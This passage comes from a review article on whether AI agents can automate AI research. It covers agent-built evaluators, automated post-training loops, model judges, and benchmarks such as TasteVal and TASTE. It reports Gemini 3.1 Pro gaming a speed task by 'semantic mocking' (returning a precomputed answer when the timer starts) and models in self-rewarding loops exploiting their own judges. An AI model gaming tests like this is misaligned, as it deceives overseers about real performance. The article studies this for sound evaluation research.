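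Suppose three models score 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 on the target, and the new evaluator gives them 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. The evaluator ranks the models correctly, so pairwise agreement is 100%, but every score is 0.4 too high, which cuts score agreement to 25. A loop that only has to keep the better of two versions still works despite that error. The error matters more when someone wants to know how large an improvement was or whether a model has reached a particular level.

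#### Results

Zhang and colleagues also built a simple comparison. They chose sixteen public collections of questions, set a quota for each, prepared the graders and drew 120 questions at random within those quotas. Nobody revised the sample or looked at the target scores. The table compares this sample with the agents' evaluators on the twelve models that completed it.

| Who built the evaluator | Score agreement | Pairwise agreement |
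|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 22.2 | 76.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 21.4 | 69.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.5 | 68.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 20.2 | 64.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7 | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17.1 | 62.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 14.2 | 65.0% |
| People, with a random draw | 13.1 | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 10.5 | 63.5% |

On all thirteen models, Grok 4.7 still had the highest pairwise agreement, at 74.9%. The ninth agent, Claude Fable 5, is missing because its evaluator used up the $120 allowed for the assessment when barely half of the scores were complete.

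Seven of the eight remaining agents beat the random sample on score agreement, but only four beat it on pairwise agreement. Two of those four were ahead by less than a percentage point, so only Grok 4.7 and Kimi K3 had a clear lead. The sample did especially well in coding, where it ordered 75% of pairs correctly, compared with 74% for Grok 4.7's evaluator. It was still a modest baseline. The experiment didn't give a human expert the same three hours and $200, so it doesn't show how the agents compare with a person doing the same job.

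No evaluator could have reached 100%, because some of the targets conflict. If one coding benchmark ranks model A above model B and another ranks them the other way round, an evaluator that gives each model a single coding score can match at most one of them. Zhang and colleagues used all the published scores to find the ordering in each area that agreed with the targets most often, and it reached only 91.2%. The best agent got about three fifths of the way from chance to that maximum.

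Score agreement is also low partly because some targets are incompatible. Six of the models average less than 1% on one coding benchmark, ProgramBench, and about 88% on another, SWE-bench Multilingual, so no single score can match both. When Zhang and colleagues kept only the eight targets with reasonably compatible scales, the best score agreement rose from about 23 to 33, which is still low.

### What the agents got wrong, and what they repaired

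Grok 4.7's evaluator ordered the models best, but it also had the most instructive fault: the agent fitted its question weights too closely to a few examples. It had searched for weights that reproduced the order of the models it could see and the gaps between them. As a result, six of its twenty professional-work questions carried 94% of the score in that area. The questions themselves were good. Weighting them all equally would have raised score agreement from 22 to 37, far above any other agent's, with almost no change in pairwise agreement.

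That evaluator also gave GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra full marks in professional work. It could distinguish strong models from weak ones but not the strongest from each other, and an improvement loop would need that second ability to determine whether a new version is better than its best one so far.

Other faults were more basic. DeepSeek V4 Pro favoured questions that code could grade easily, and some of them gave away the answer, such as one that asked for a count of letters and supplied the count. As a result, many models came close to full marks. On GPT-6 Astra's spreadsheet questions, 46 of 96 answers hit the length limit before reaching a result. Removing the questions made its evaluator much worse, so they were helping to separate the models, but some of that separation may have reflected which models could finish within the limit rather than which were better at spreadsheets.

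The agents caught some of their own mistakes. When a model lost a mark for leaving out an average, GPT-6 Astra found that the question had never asked for one and corrected the question. It also loosened a grading guide that required one particular design for an open-ended brief. GLM-5.3 fixed wrong answers in its answer key. A careful person would make the same kinds of checks, but fixing individual questions did not ensure a good overall ranking. Kimi K3 added five harder coding problems after its early ones proved too easy, which slightly lowered its pairwise agreement.

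The results on cost are more encouraging. Running Grok 4.7's evaluator on all thirteen models cost under $9, compared with $105 for the one built by Claude Opus 5 and $109 for the one built by Claude Fable 5.1. Grok 4.7's evaluator used short answers that a program could check, while Fable 5.1's used longer professional tasks and paid for another model to grade many of them. The cheapest evaluator to run in this group also ranked the models best, so an agent-built evaluator need not be too expensive for a loop to use often.

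#### What people had already decided

People built all fourteen targets. They decided which abilities mattered, found or wrote suitable tasks, and settled what counted as a good answer. Zhang and colleagues then chose the targets and weighted them equally. The agents had to reproduce those judgments with fewer resources, which is a useful skill but a narrower one than deciding what new models should be able to do. Once a benchmark saturates, a loop needs an evaluator that can measure what the old benchmark no longer can, and agreement with the old benchmark would be a poor guide to whether it does.

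Each agent also had only one attempt, so the ranking of the agents may be partly luck. Zhang and colleagues estimated how much the comparisons depend on which models they tested, but not how much an agent's result would change on a second attempt. Three hours is very little time for designing a benchmark, and the agents did not include Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, so the best current systems might do better.

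### What 75% agreement would mean in a loop

Putting three quarters of pairs in the right order sounds adequate, but a loop does something more demanding when it picks one winner from many candidates. Suppose an agent produces 100 versions of a system and the loop keeps the one with the highest score. Assume that true quality and score are jointly normal. This means that each follows a bell curve and a single correlation, *r*, describes the link between them. The probability that the scores put two randomly chosen versions in the right order is then

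pairwise agreement = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

Setting this equal to 0.75 gives a correlation of r = sin(π/4), or about 0.71. A perfect evaluator would gain about 2.5 standard deviations of true quality, by the same arithmetic as for the luckiest of 100 equally good methods. An imperfect evaluator's average gain is that figure multiplied by the correlation, which here is 0.71 × 2.5, or about 1.8.

| Evaluator | Pairwise agreement | Correlation with quality | Average gain from the top scorer of 100 |
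|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Random sample of public questions | 68% | 0.54 | 1.4 |
| Best agent-built evaluator | 75% | 0.71 | 1.8 |
| Ceiling in EvalResearchBench | 91% | 0.96 | 2.4 |
| Perfect | 100% | 1 | 2.5 |

The loop still makes progress with a 75% evaluator, but it needs roughly six times as many versions to gain 1.8 standard deviations as it would with a perfect evaluator, when about 16 would be enough. These figures treat agreement with the targets as agreement with true quality. The targets are imperfect measures too, so the figures could be too high or too low.

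Versions from one loop would probably be harder to rank than the thirteen models, which came from different developers and ranged from small open models to some of the strongest available. Two versions from the same loop might differ by a single setting. A correlation of 0.71 results when the random error in a score is as large as the real spread in quality. If the error stayed the same and the versions varied only a quarter as much in quality, the correlation would fall to 0.24 and pairwise agreement to 58%. The top scorer of 100 versions would then be only 0.6 standard deviations better than the average version, and that standard deviation would be a quarter as large.

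That calculation may be too pessimistic. Versions of the same system tend to have the same quirks, so a badly chosen question may favour or penalise them all equally and leave their order intact. A loop could also use more questions to reduce the effect of chance, though this wouldn't help if they were the wrong kind of question. When Zhang and colleagues drew random subsets of questions from three of the agents' evaluators, pairwise agreement varied by about 4 percentage points between draws of 10 questions and by less than 2 between draws of 90.

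The example also leaves out reward hacking. None of the thirteen models had been trained against the agents' evaluators. A real loop would select for high scores in every round, which would make the scores a less reliable measure of quality.

### A loop that outgrew its own score

The strongest evidence that an automated system can cope with this comes from Amazon's A-Evolve-Training, which Chen and colleagues gave as their nearest example of a fully closed loop. *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system ran the post-training of a 30-billion-parameter language model. Post-training follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text and teaches it to perform particular kinds of task well. The system's aim was to win a public competition set by the chip company NVIDIA, in which entrants all trained the same model to solve logic puzzles.

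The system worked in four rounds. In each, eight identical agents started from the same human-written training code. One ran it unchanged to show how much results varied by chance, and seven tried different changes to the data or the training. Another agent then collected their results in a report, which a final agent used to write the search plan for the next round.

The system had two scores. It could calculate an internal one for itself, and NVIDIA's leaderboard supplied an external one.

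| Round | What the system was doing | Internal score | Leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Human-written training code | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | Improving basic training settings | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | Combining successful changes | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | Raising the internal score | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | Seeking changes that would carry over to the leaderboard | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The internal and leaderboard scores rose together for two rounds. In round 3, the agents concentrated on equations, the type of puzzle on which the model looked weakest. They raised the internal score for equations from about 0.65 to as high as 0.82 and the overall internal score to a record, but the leaderboard score barely moved. When they tried giving equations less weight in training, the internal score for equations fell, but the leaderboard score did not get worse.

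Together, these experiments suggested that equations were not limiting the model's performance. The planning agent therefore rewrote its search plan. It had been asking for a higher internal score, and now asked for changes that might lower that score while raising the leaderboard score, such as rebalancing the types of puzzle in the training data. The final model scored 0.86, one point behind the top human entry, and ranked eighth of about 4,000 at the start of June.

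#### What people had fixed

Shi and colleagues present this as a system that changed what counted as evidence, but people had done much of the work that made the change possible. They supplied:

- the starting model, data pipeline and training code, which they had checked and which no agent could permanently overwrite
- the code that calculated the internal score
- the form of the report, which included a section comparing the internal score with the leaderboard
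- permanent rules for the planning agent, which Shi and colleagues call a constitution

Under the constitution, the planning agent had to treat the leaderboard as authoritative, use the gap between the two scores as a warning sign, and try a different kind of change if the leaderboard score stalled for two rounds. NVIDIA supplied the leaderboard. The system therefore never had to work out which score to trust. If the internal score had been the only one, round 3 would have looked like the system's most successful round.

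Still, unlike most of the loops in the previous section, the agents found the type of puzzle on which the internal score was misleading, tested that finding with experiments that could have disproved it, and acted on the result. They also began using a reweighted internal score to choose between saved versions of the model, which is a small step towards building an evaluator. A human team would count this as good research practice, and many teams would have taken longer to give up on a score that kept rising.

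There is little evidence that the new plan helped. The leaderboard score rose by only 0.01 in the last round, and by round 2 repeated training runs already varied too much for small gains in the internal score to be reliable. The system also checked the leaderboard after every round, so that score was not fully held out. Shi and colleagues note that they ran the whole process only once. They have since applied it to models with 120 and 550 billion parameters, but had no human entries at those sizes to compare against.

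### Changing the tests while keeping the target

A newer system gives agents more control over their tests but doesn't let them change the final test. In *Sage-Evolve-Preview*, published in November 2026 by researchers in China, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly trains a 35-billion-parameter model to do better on one benchmark. Such systems tend to stall. The paper cites an analysis of 1,338 agent runs in which agents carried out experiments well but rarely reconsidered their approach when progress stopped.

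The proposed remedy is to give the agent more informative tests at that point. The agent first breaks the overall score down by type of failure. In one case, this showed that the model's answers were running too long and getting cut off because the training examples were in the wrong format. If a finer breakdown turns up nothing new, the agent adds harder questions. When those stop helping, it adds a related benchmark. It keeps new training data that improves scores on either these tests or the original benchmark, as long as the original score doesn't fall by more than a small amount.

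The researchers ran this system separately on eight benchmarks and compared it with a version that received only the original benchmark's score. The average was 73.7 with the changing tests and 66.4 without them. Both figures are probably a little high, because the researchers reported each loop's best version on the same benchmark that had guided it. They also ran the improved harness unchanged on PostTrainBench, a separate set of seven training tasks. It raised the average there from 35.7 to 42.3 with Claude Opus 4.8 as the agent, and from 30.3 to 37.2 with GLM-5.2. This is better evidence because those tasks were not used to improve the harness.

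Agents can improve their own feedback during a project, which seems to help a lot. But *Sage-Evolve-Preview* keeps the original benchmark, the evaluator and the checks on new data outside the agent's control, so that the agent can't raise its score by making its own test easier. People also set the order in which the agent tries new kinds of test, and the related benchmarks the agent adds already exist.

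The same division of labour appears on a smaller scale in *EvoMaster* (2026). Its agent had to train a small model for GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, and built a quick test of its own. The model scored zero on the agent's test, which showed that it was writing its answers in a form the official grader couldn't read. The agent fixed the training data, and the model's final score on the official test was 30%, where guessing would earn 25%. The agent's test was good at finding a fault, but it didn't have to establish whether the model knew any science.

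### Models as judges

For many kinds of work, such as reports and research proposals, no program can check the answer and no leaderboard exists. A common substitute is to have a model grade the work. In a self-rewarding loop, the same model writes several answers, grades them and then trains on the ones it graded highest. The improved model writes and grades the answers in the next round. This method costs little and can cover almost any subject, and nobody has to build a new benchmark when the old one saturates.

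Training pushes the model towards whatever the judge scores highly. If the judge gives slightly higher scores to longer answers, the answers will get longer and the scores will rise, but nothing inside the loop will show that quality has stayed the same. In the research that Chen and colleagues surveyed, models trained in self-rewarding loops do learn to exploit their own judges.

Chen and colleagues also describe a change in how researchers handle models' self-criticism. Earlier work showed that models mostly can't correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying can make their answers worse. Almost every new system in the survey therefore bases its criticism on something external, such as running the code or looking up a source. Even where self-revision helps, it may help with the wrong things. In a study of literary translation across nine models and seven language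 pairs, it mainly improved fluency and style and was less reliable at making the translation more faithful to the original.

Models that write their own training material can have similar problems. *AnE* (2026) compared several ways of training a model that handles both images and text. When a teacher model wrote new questions and worked solutions, performance improved for two rounds and then declined. The test used older models and only a few rounds, so it doesn't show that current systems would decline the same way.

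A model judge can still be useful inside a loop if something else checks its verdicts. It can catch obvious cheating, as in the *EvilGenie* tests, but ranking two honest pieces of work of similar quality is harder. Judges may also be biased, since Epoch AI found that recent models preferred their own output to better human work. A judge with that preference could reward each new version for resembling the last.

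## Can AI systems choose the next experiment?

A reliable evaluator can score an experiment, but the system still has to decide which experiment to run. Each experiment uses computing time, and a research project usually has too many ideas to test them all. Even when a person has set the problem, deciding what to try next and when to give up on an idea takes a lot of judgement.

### Separating the choice of experiments from the coding

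*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of eight AI research tasks, provides the most detailed measurement of this skill. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks private so that future models can't train on them, but they published an example in the same format. In it, an AI system chooses 500 million tokens (short pieces of text) from a pool of about five billion tokens of raw web pages in nine languages. A small language model trains on the selection, and the score is its average prediction error, with every language counting equally. The pool has over a billion tokens of German and only 12 million of Zulu, so one decision is how many times to repeat the Zulu text. Testing each idea takes computing time.

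A model could do badly on such a task because it chooses poor experiments or because it writes poor code. To measure the choice of experiments separately, Jaffe and Sherburn split the work between two agents. The model being tested acts as the Researcher, which describes experiments and reads the reports but can't write or run experiment code. The Coder, which is always Claude Opus 4.8, carries out the experiments but can't fill in missing details, suggest follow-ups or explain the results. Automatic monitors check that both stay within their roles.

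A run ends after 40 hours of computing on one NVIDIA H100, a data-centre chip, or after 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever comes first. Time the Researcher spends thinking while the chip is idle doesn't count towards the 40 hours. The Researcher sees a validation score for each submission, but its final result is the score on test data it never sees.

Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, who had the same limits and directed the same Coder. The baseline is the best expert attempt on each task, which is harder to beat than a typical attempt because the experts' results varied a lot.

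### The compute multiplier

TasteVal's main measure is how much computing a model needs compared with the experts:

compute multiplier = expert's chip-hours to reach score S / model's chip-hours to reach score S

S is the highest score that both reached. The made-up example below scales scores so that the expert's final score is 1.

| | Score after 10 hours | After 20 hours | After 40 hours | Compute multiplier |
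|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Model A | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 20 / 40 = 0.5 |
| Model B | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 40 / 20 = 2 |

Model A takes all 40 hours to reach a score of 0.9, which the expert reached in 20. Model B matches the expert's final score of 1.0 in half the time. Its further gain to 1.1 doesn't affect the multiplier, because the expert never scored above 1.0.

This makes a direct comparison with the experts uninformative for models that are much better or worse than they are. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare each model with a reference of similar ability (GPT-4, the experts or Claude Opus 5.0), then convert the result using the ratios between the references. The figure for the newest models depends on this conversion.

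The table gives results for some of the models, including the strongest. The final score is 0 for a naive baseline and 1 for the best expert.

| Model | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.08) | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06 to 0.21) | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16 to 0.54) | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45 to 1.78) | 1.01 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77 to 3.02) | 1.13 |
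| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75 to 3.70) | 1.09 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15 to 4.37) | 1.14 |

Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with chip time as the best experts. It was the only model in the standard set-up whose whole interval was above 1. The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks and a model's multiplier can differ by orders of magnitude between them. An Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average, while an expert's cost $9,123, mostly in salary.

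Splitting the work between the Researcher and the Coder doesn't seem to have distorted the results. Opus 4.8's multiplier was 0.80 when it did both jobs and 0.84 when it was the Researcher directing the Coder.

### Why efficiency has risen faster than final scores

The compute multiplier of the leading models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025. Since then it has doubled about every 3.0 months (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). But final scores have doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, and Jaffe and Sherburn found no statistically significant break in that trend.

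Both trends can be true because extra computing raises the score only slightly. In the made-up example, each doubling of chip time adds only 0.1 to the score. Model B's multiplier is four times Model A's, yet its final score is only 22% higher. The real results follow the same pattern. Between GPT-5.2 and Opus 5.5, the multiplier rose about eightfold and the final score rose 63%.

This relationship might also explain much of the apparent break. Between GPT-4 and Opus 5.5, each doubling of the multiplier came with a gain in final score of about

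(1.14 − 0.22) / log₂(2.30 / 0.03) ≈ 0.15

A score that doubles every 14.6 months grows by about 15% every three months. A model that scores 0.25 would gain about 0.04 in that time, which is roughly a quarter of a doubling in the multiplier. A model at the experts' level would gain 0.15, which is a full doubling. Steady growth in final scores would therefore make the multiplier grow faster as models approached the experts' level, even if nothing unusual happened in December 2025. This rough calculation doesn't rule out a real change at that point, but it makes the three-month doubling time weak evidence of a sudden jump in ability.

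The better measure depends on the purpose. Forecasts of AI progress use this kind of efficiency as an input because a company that is short of chips can use every hour it saves to run more experiments. The slower trend in final scores is more informative about results that no expert has reached.

### Where the experts still did better

The models were worse than the experts at deciding whether a result meant anything. In the records Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between repeated runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It also tended to put several training runs into one experiment, so it rarely abandoned an idea partway through, while the experts usually changed one thing at a time.

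Choosing well also depends on foreseeing results, since there is little point in running an experiment whose outcome is obvious. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models the descriptions of 1,173 past experiments and the earlier scores from each run, and asked them to predict the next score. Always guessing that the score will stay the same gives a baseline error, and random variation sets a minimum error. Models have closed about half the gap between the two. If the trend continued, they would not close 90% of it until around October 2030. So the best models are more efficient than the experts even though they often can't predict how their experiments will turn out. The test has no human comparison, and experts may find such predictions just as hard.

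More thinking seems to help. Claude Opus 5.0 had a multiplier of 0.58 at its lowest reasoning setting and 1.29 at its highest. Jaffe and Sherburn also tried a version that had to keep working between experiments until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. This version often wrote down numerical predictions in advance and the conditions under which it would stop an experiment. It was 1.38 times as efficient as the ordinary version at the highest setting, although the interval, from 0.86 to 2.18, is also consistent with no gain. If the gain is real, some of the models' poor habits may come from how people run them and be fairly easy to fix.

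### Does TasteVal measure taste?

In October 2026 the AI researchers David Pfau and Dylan Hadfield-Menell objected that TasteVal measures optimisation of a metric rather than taste. The objection is understandable because the Researcher gets a score for every submission, and that score predicts the final one well, since the validation and test data are of the same kind. A model can make progress by trying changes and keeping those that raise the score, much as the loops in AIDE² do, without having to assess whether the score is worth raising.

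Jaffe and Sherburn use the usual broad definition of research taste, which includes picking problems, but they say TasteVal covers only the experimental part, with the problem already fixed. They acknowledge that forecasts based on their trend will overestimate the pace of progress if the ability to pick problems improves more slowly. Part of the dispute is therefore about whether the experimental part alone should count as research taste.

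One of TasteVal's side experiments bears on how much the models rely on a visible score. Jaffe and Sherburn made "messy" versions of four tasks, in which the Researcher was told that a hidden score existed but not how the Coder would calculate it, and had no validation data. The multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Claude Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for the older Opus 4.5. With only four tasks, neither fall is statistically significant. The comparison also puts the models at a disadvantage, because the experts' results still came from the ordinary versions.

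The models could work without a score to follow, and they built their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often used public data selected as a likely match for the hidden test. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, but results on that data often predicted the final score poorly. The objection still matters because removing the score seems to have cut the models' efficiency by about half. Even the messy tasks had a fixed goal that a person had chosen.

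TasteVal's analysis of novelty gives the objection more support. A model with web access classified 540 of the submissions by comparing them with published research, and found none with a major component that was missing from the literature. Most of the submissions from the more efficient runs combined known methods. A search of about 1,600 experiments from the best runs, including failed ones, also found no inventions. But the experts didn't invent anything by this standard either. Of their submissions, 20% followed standard recipes, 72% combined known methods and 8% modified one. The tasks apparently reward well-chosen combinations, so they can't show whether people or models are better at inventing methods.

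Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *AI #189* that AIs are good at the kind of research taste that people can measure. Hall and Myers (2026) make a broader claim in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, citing analyses of experimental taste as evidence that AI's ability to direct its own research has doubled every three months. TasteVal doesn't support such a broad claim, and in Hall and Myers's own study of political economy, the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published but mostly failed to pick better questions. A different benchmark, TASTE (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), is closer to measuring that skill. It tests whether models judge research proposals as experienced researchers do.

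### Choosing the next step in real research sessions

TasteVal's tasks are artificial, and most give the Researcher a clear score. Anthropic studied real work sessions from January to March 2026, in which its researchers investigated open-ended problems with Claude, often without such a score. A typical problem was finding out why a training run kept crashing.

The company picked 129 moments when a researcher had chosen a direction that led the session off course before it recovered. It showed various Claude models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step. The judge preferred the suggestion from Claude Opus 4.5, the best model from November 2025, 51% of the time, and the suggestion from Claude Mythos Preview, in April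 2026, 64% of the time.

Anthropic notes that it deliberately picked moments when the human choice had room for improvement, so these figures don't mean that Claude chose better than the company's researchers in general. When Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

The two results allow a rough estimate of what would happen over a whole session. If a fraction *w* of a researcher's decisions were weak and the rest were strong, the judge would prefer the model's suggestions at a rate of

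0.64*w* + 0.20(1 − *w*)

This reaches 50% only when *w* is about 0.68, which means the researcher would have to take a detour at about two thirds of all decisions before the model did better overall. Real decisions don't divide neatly into weak and strong, but few experienced researchers are likely to take detours that often.

The comparison is also uneven because the judge had evidence that the researcher's choice led to a detour, but had to predict the outcome of the model's suggestion, which nobody had tried. A suggestion may look good partly because it differs from a choice known to have failed. The judge was itself a Claude model and may have favoured reasoning like its own. The 20% result shows that it didn't always prefer Claude, but a smaller bias could remain.

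The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone, because both models faced the same moments and the selection affected them equally. With 129 moments, chance could easily move each figure by about 8 percentage points either way, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Anthropic calls the result an early signal, which seems about right. The models are several months old, and current ones might score higher on the same test.

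A model that sometimes makes better choices than the researcher can be useful long before its choices are better on average. It could suggest an alternative when a session seems to be going wrong, and the researcher could decide whether to take it. But the researcher would still have to recognise which suggestions are good.

### How agents respond to what they find

*Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined whether agents learn from their experiments over a long run, which a single next step can't show. It recorded how seven models worked through 36 engineering and research tasks, with three attempts at each. The tests ran in June and July 2026 and included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which newer models have since replaced. Every task started from working but deliberately inefficient code, and a program scored the agent's progress.

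One of the measures, feedback control, has two parts. Retention compares the final score with the best score during the run, so an agent loses marks for finishing below its best. Recovery measures how much of a lost score the agent regains after a bad change, and how quickly. The models' overall marks ranged from 0.772 to 0.928 out of 1.

LongCat-2.0, one of the weaker models overall, got the highest mark. It had relatively few scored rounds per run and rarely had a setback, so the test provided little evidence of how it would handle one. Gemini 3.1 Pro also got a high mark, 0.920, but averaged only two or three rounds and received just 32% of the available credit for recovery. The evidence of good judgement is stronger for Opus 4.7, which kept 98% of its best score over nearly twelve rounds per run and received 71% of the credit for recovery.

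Two models with similar final scores could also reach them in very different ways. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 84% of its best score on its first scored attempt and improved little afterwards. GPT-5.5 started at 45% of its best score and made most of its progress through further experiments. A benchmark that reports only final scores would rate the two as almost equal, though GPT-5.5 gained much more from its experiments.

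The agents did worst on feedback control in the model development tasks, which were the closest to AI research. Almost all of their changes in these tasks ran correctly, but they had trouble keeping improvements, and their average score was 0.743.

#### Learning from earlier attempts

Li and colleagues tested whether agents use what they have learned by stopping runs near the midpoint and continuing each one in two ways. One copy of the agent kept its history, while the other started from the same code without the earlier conversation, notes or code comments. They compared the next version each copy produced.

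Keeping the history raised the average scores of six of the seven models, by between 0.036 (Opus 4.7) and 0.145 (LongCat-2.0) on a scale from 0 to 1. Opus 4.7 may have gained less because it could find good solutions without the history. Kimi K2.7 Code's average score fell by 0.013, although the history helped it on more tasks than it hurt. Agents with a history could avoid approaches that had already failed and reuse settings that had worked, but some held on to a wrong conclusion or kept refining an approach that could not be improved further.

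Lessons from one task were less reliable on another. DeepSeek V4 Pro improved the most, by 0.093, after writing itself reminders to check constraints and undo failed changes. Opus 4.7 spent six rounds trying to store answers for reuse, a trick from an earlier task, although most of the new inputs appeared only once. Gemini 3.1 Pro learned to cheat, and its notes recommended a technique it called "semantic mocking". On a task about speeding up a calculation, it worked out the answer during the warm-up and returned the stored copy when the timer started. Its best score on that task rose by 0.62, although the calculation was no faster.

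Simple instructions can reduce some failures of judgement. Li and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 revise the harness around LongCat-2.0 over four rounds. The new harness included instructions to restore the best version before finishing and to check after every five saved changes whether progress had stalled. On one task, the agent responded by rewriting its Python code in C, a faster language, instead of continuing to make small edits, and its score rose from about 0.37 to 0.68. The revised harness also helped on similar tasks and gave GPT-5.5 a small improvement, but had no clear benefit on unrelated tasks.

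As in TasteVal, better use of feedback rarely led to new methods. Li and colleagues examined the best solution for each of 252 combinations of model and task, and judged only three to be novel. They describe the agents as closer to engineering optimisers than to fully autonomous researchers. That description fits mid-2026 models on tasks with a fixed score, where combining known techniques is often sensible.

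## Can AI systems choose which questions are worth studying?

In most of these tests, including TasteVal and the weak-to-strong project, people had already chosen the question. Testing whether a system can pick a good question is much harder, because there is no way to score a question on the day someone asks it.

The value of a research question may become clear only years later, once other researchers have built on the answer. Citations come sooner, and *TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) uses how quickly papers collect them as a sign that the research was a good choice. But papers also get cited because their topics are fashionable or their authors are well known. Asking experts is quicker, but they often disagree.

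### A benchmark built from experts' preferences

Baig and colleagues encountered this disagreement while building TASTE, published in August 2026. They asked ten AI safety researchers to compare research proposals. At first, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals on the same question was better only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

Baig and colleagues started with 93 human-written proposals for four-month projects and had Claude Opus 4.6 work backwards from each one to a question that might have prompted it. One question was what research would help when defences score well on benchmarks but fail against new attacks in real use. Baig and colleagues discarded questions that were vague or gave away the original idea, added some of their own, and ended up with 45. Opus 4.6 then wrote new proposals for these questions, and several rounds of filtering, mostly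 by the same model, left three for each question, or 135 in total.

Four researchers scored each set of three on a scale from 1 (typical language model output) to 5 (the standard of a full-time AI safety researcher). They also recorded their confidence, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Recordings of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal. In 23%, they had different expectations about the facts, such as how widely a technique would work. In another 21%, they gave different weight to importance, novelty and the chance of success. A conversation can clear up a misreading, but the other disagreements are about the judgements that make up skill in picking problems.

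Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher, after the discussion, was strongly confident about both and had scored them at least two points apart. They treated that researcher's preference as the correct answer. They also let each proposal appear in at most ten pairs, which left 92 pairs from 50 proposals.

To estimate how well another person would do, the study used scores for the same proposals from researchers outside that discussion. These scores favoured the same proposal 77% of the time. Agreement was 83% when a single outside researcher had scored both proposals, but there were only 50 such pairs.

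#### How the models did

Claude Fable 5 did best, matching the experts' preference on 60% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The other 18 models scored within the range that guessing could produce. They included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models available at the time.

Even 60% is weak evidence of skill. On 92 pairs, the standard error for a model that guesses is

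√(0.5 × 0.5 / 92) ≈ 0.052

or about 5 percentage points. If all 19 models were guessing independently, the best of them would score about 60% on average. There are some signs that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing. Its score rose from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at the maximum, and from 46% to 58% in a harder version in which it scored one proposal at a time. But both versions used the same 92 pairs, so they don't provide independent confirmation.

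Some of the models' errors may be easy to fix. Despite instructions not to, the models focused on how well a proposal answered its question when both proposals answered the same one. Hiding the question raised their accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points. Fable 5 reached 69% on the other 74 pairs. If that figure comes from the same set-up as the overall 60%, Fable 5 got only about a quarter of the 18 right, which is worse than guessing. Models also changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points when Baig and colleagues swapped the order of the proposals.

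#### What agreement with experts can show

TASTE measures whether a model shares experts' preferences, and experts can be wrong. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and two researchers each spot it with probability *a*, making their errors independently. They then agree with probability

a² + (1 − a)²

This equals 0.77 when *a* is about 0.87. A model whose answers were all correct would therefore match the benchmark's answers only 87% of the time. Real researchers also share assumptions, so their errors are not independent, and a model that avoided a mistake common to the whole field would score lower for it.

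Keeping only confident judgements made the answers more reliable, but it also removed many of the close decisions that research leaders face, so the 77% figure can't be taken as the rate at which experts agree about research proposals in general. An unusual idea that divides experts was unlikely to get into the benchmark, and some of the most valuable questions may start out as ideas like this.

The researchers also had only 90 minutes to score 15 proposals before the discussion, or six minutes per proposal. A commenter on the forum post by Baig and colleagues doubted that the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

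The larger limitation is that nobody carried out the proposals. Choosing between two proposals is also a narrower skill than thinking of a good one, and the questions behind these proposals came largely from people's earlier projects. TASTE is therefore stronger evidence that the models of August 2026 couldn't replace these experts than that they couldn't recognise good research. Baig and colleagues did not test Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out later.

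### What happened when people carried out the ideas

*The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025) is the most direct comparison of AI and human ideas. Chenglei Si and colleagues had earlier found that reviewers rated a language model's research ideas as more novel than experts'. To test whether that advantage would last once the ideas were carried out, they recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one an idea written by either an expert or a model. Each researcher spent around 100 hours on the experiments and wrote a four-page paper. Other experts then reviewed the projects without knowing where the ideas had come from.

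*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), a study of how research ideas develop, gives the detailed results. The comparison covered 24 AI ideas and 19 human ones, and 58 reviewers wrote 181 reviews. The table shows how average scores changed from the written idea to the finished project.

| Measure | AI ideas | Human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
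| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

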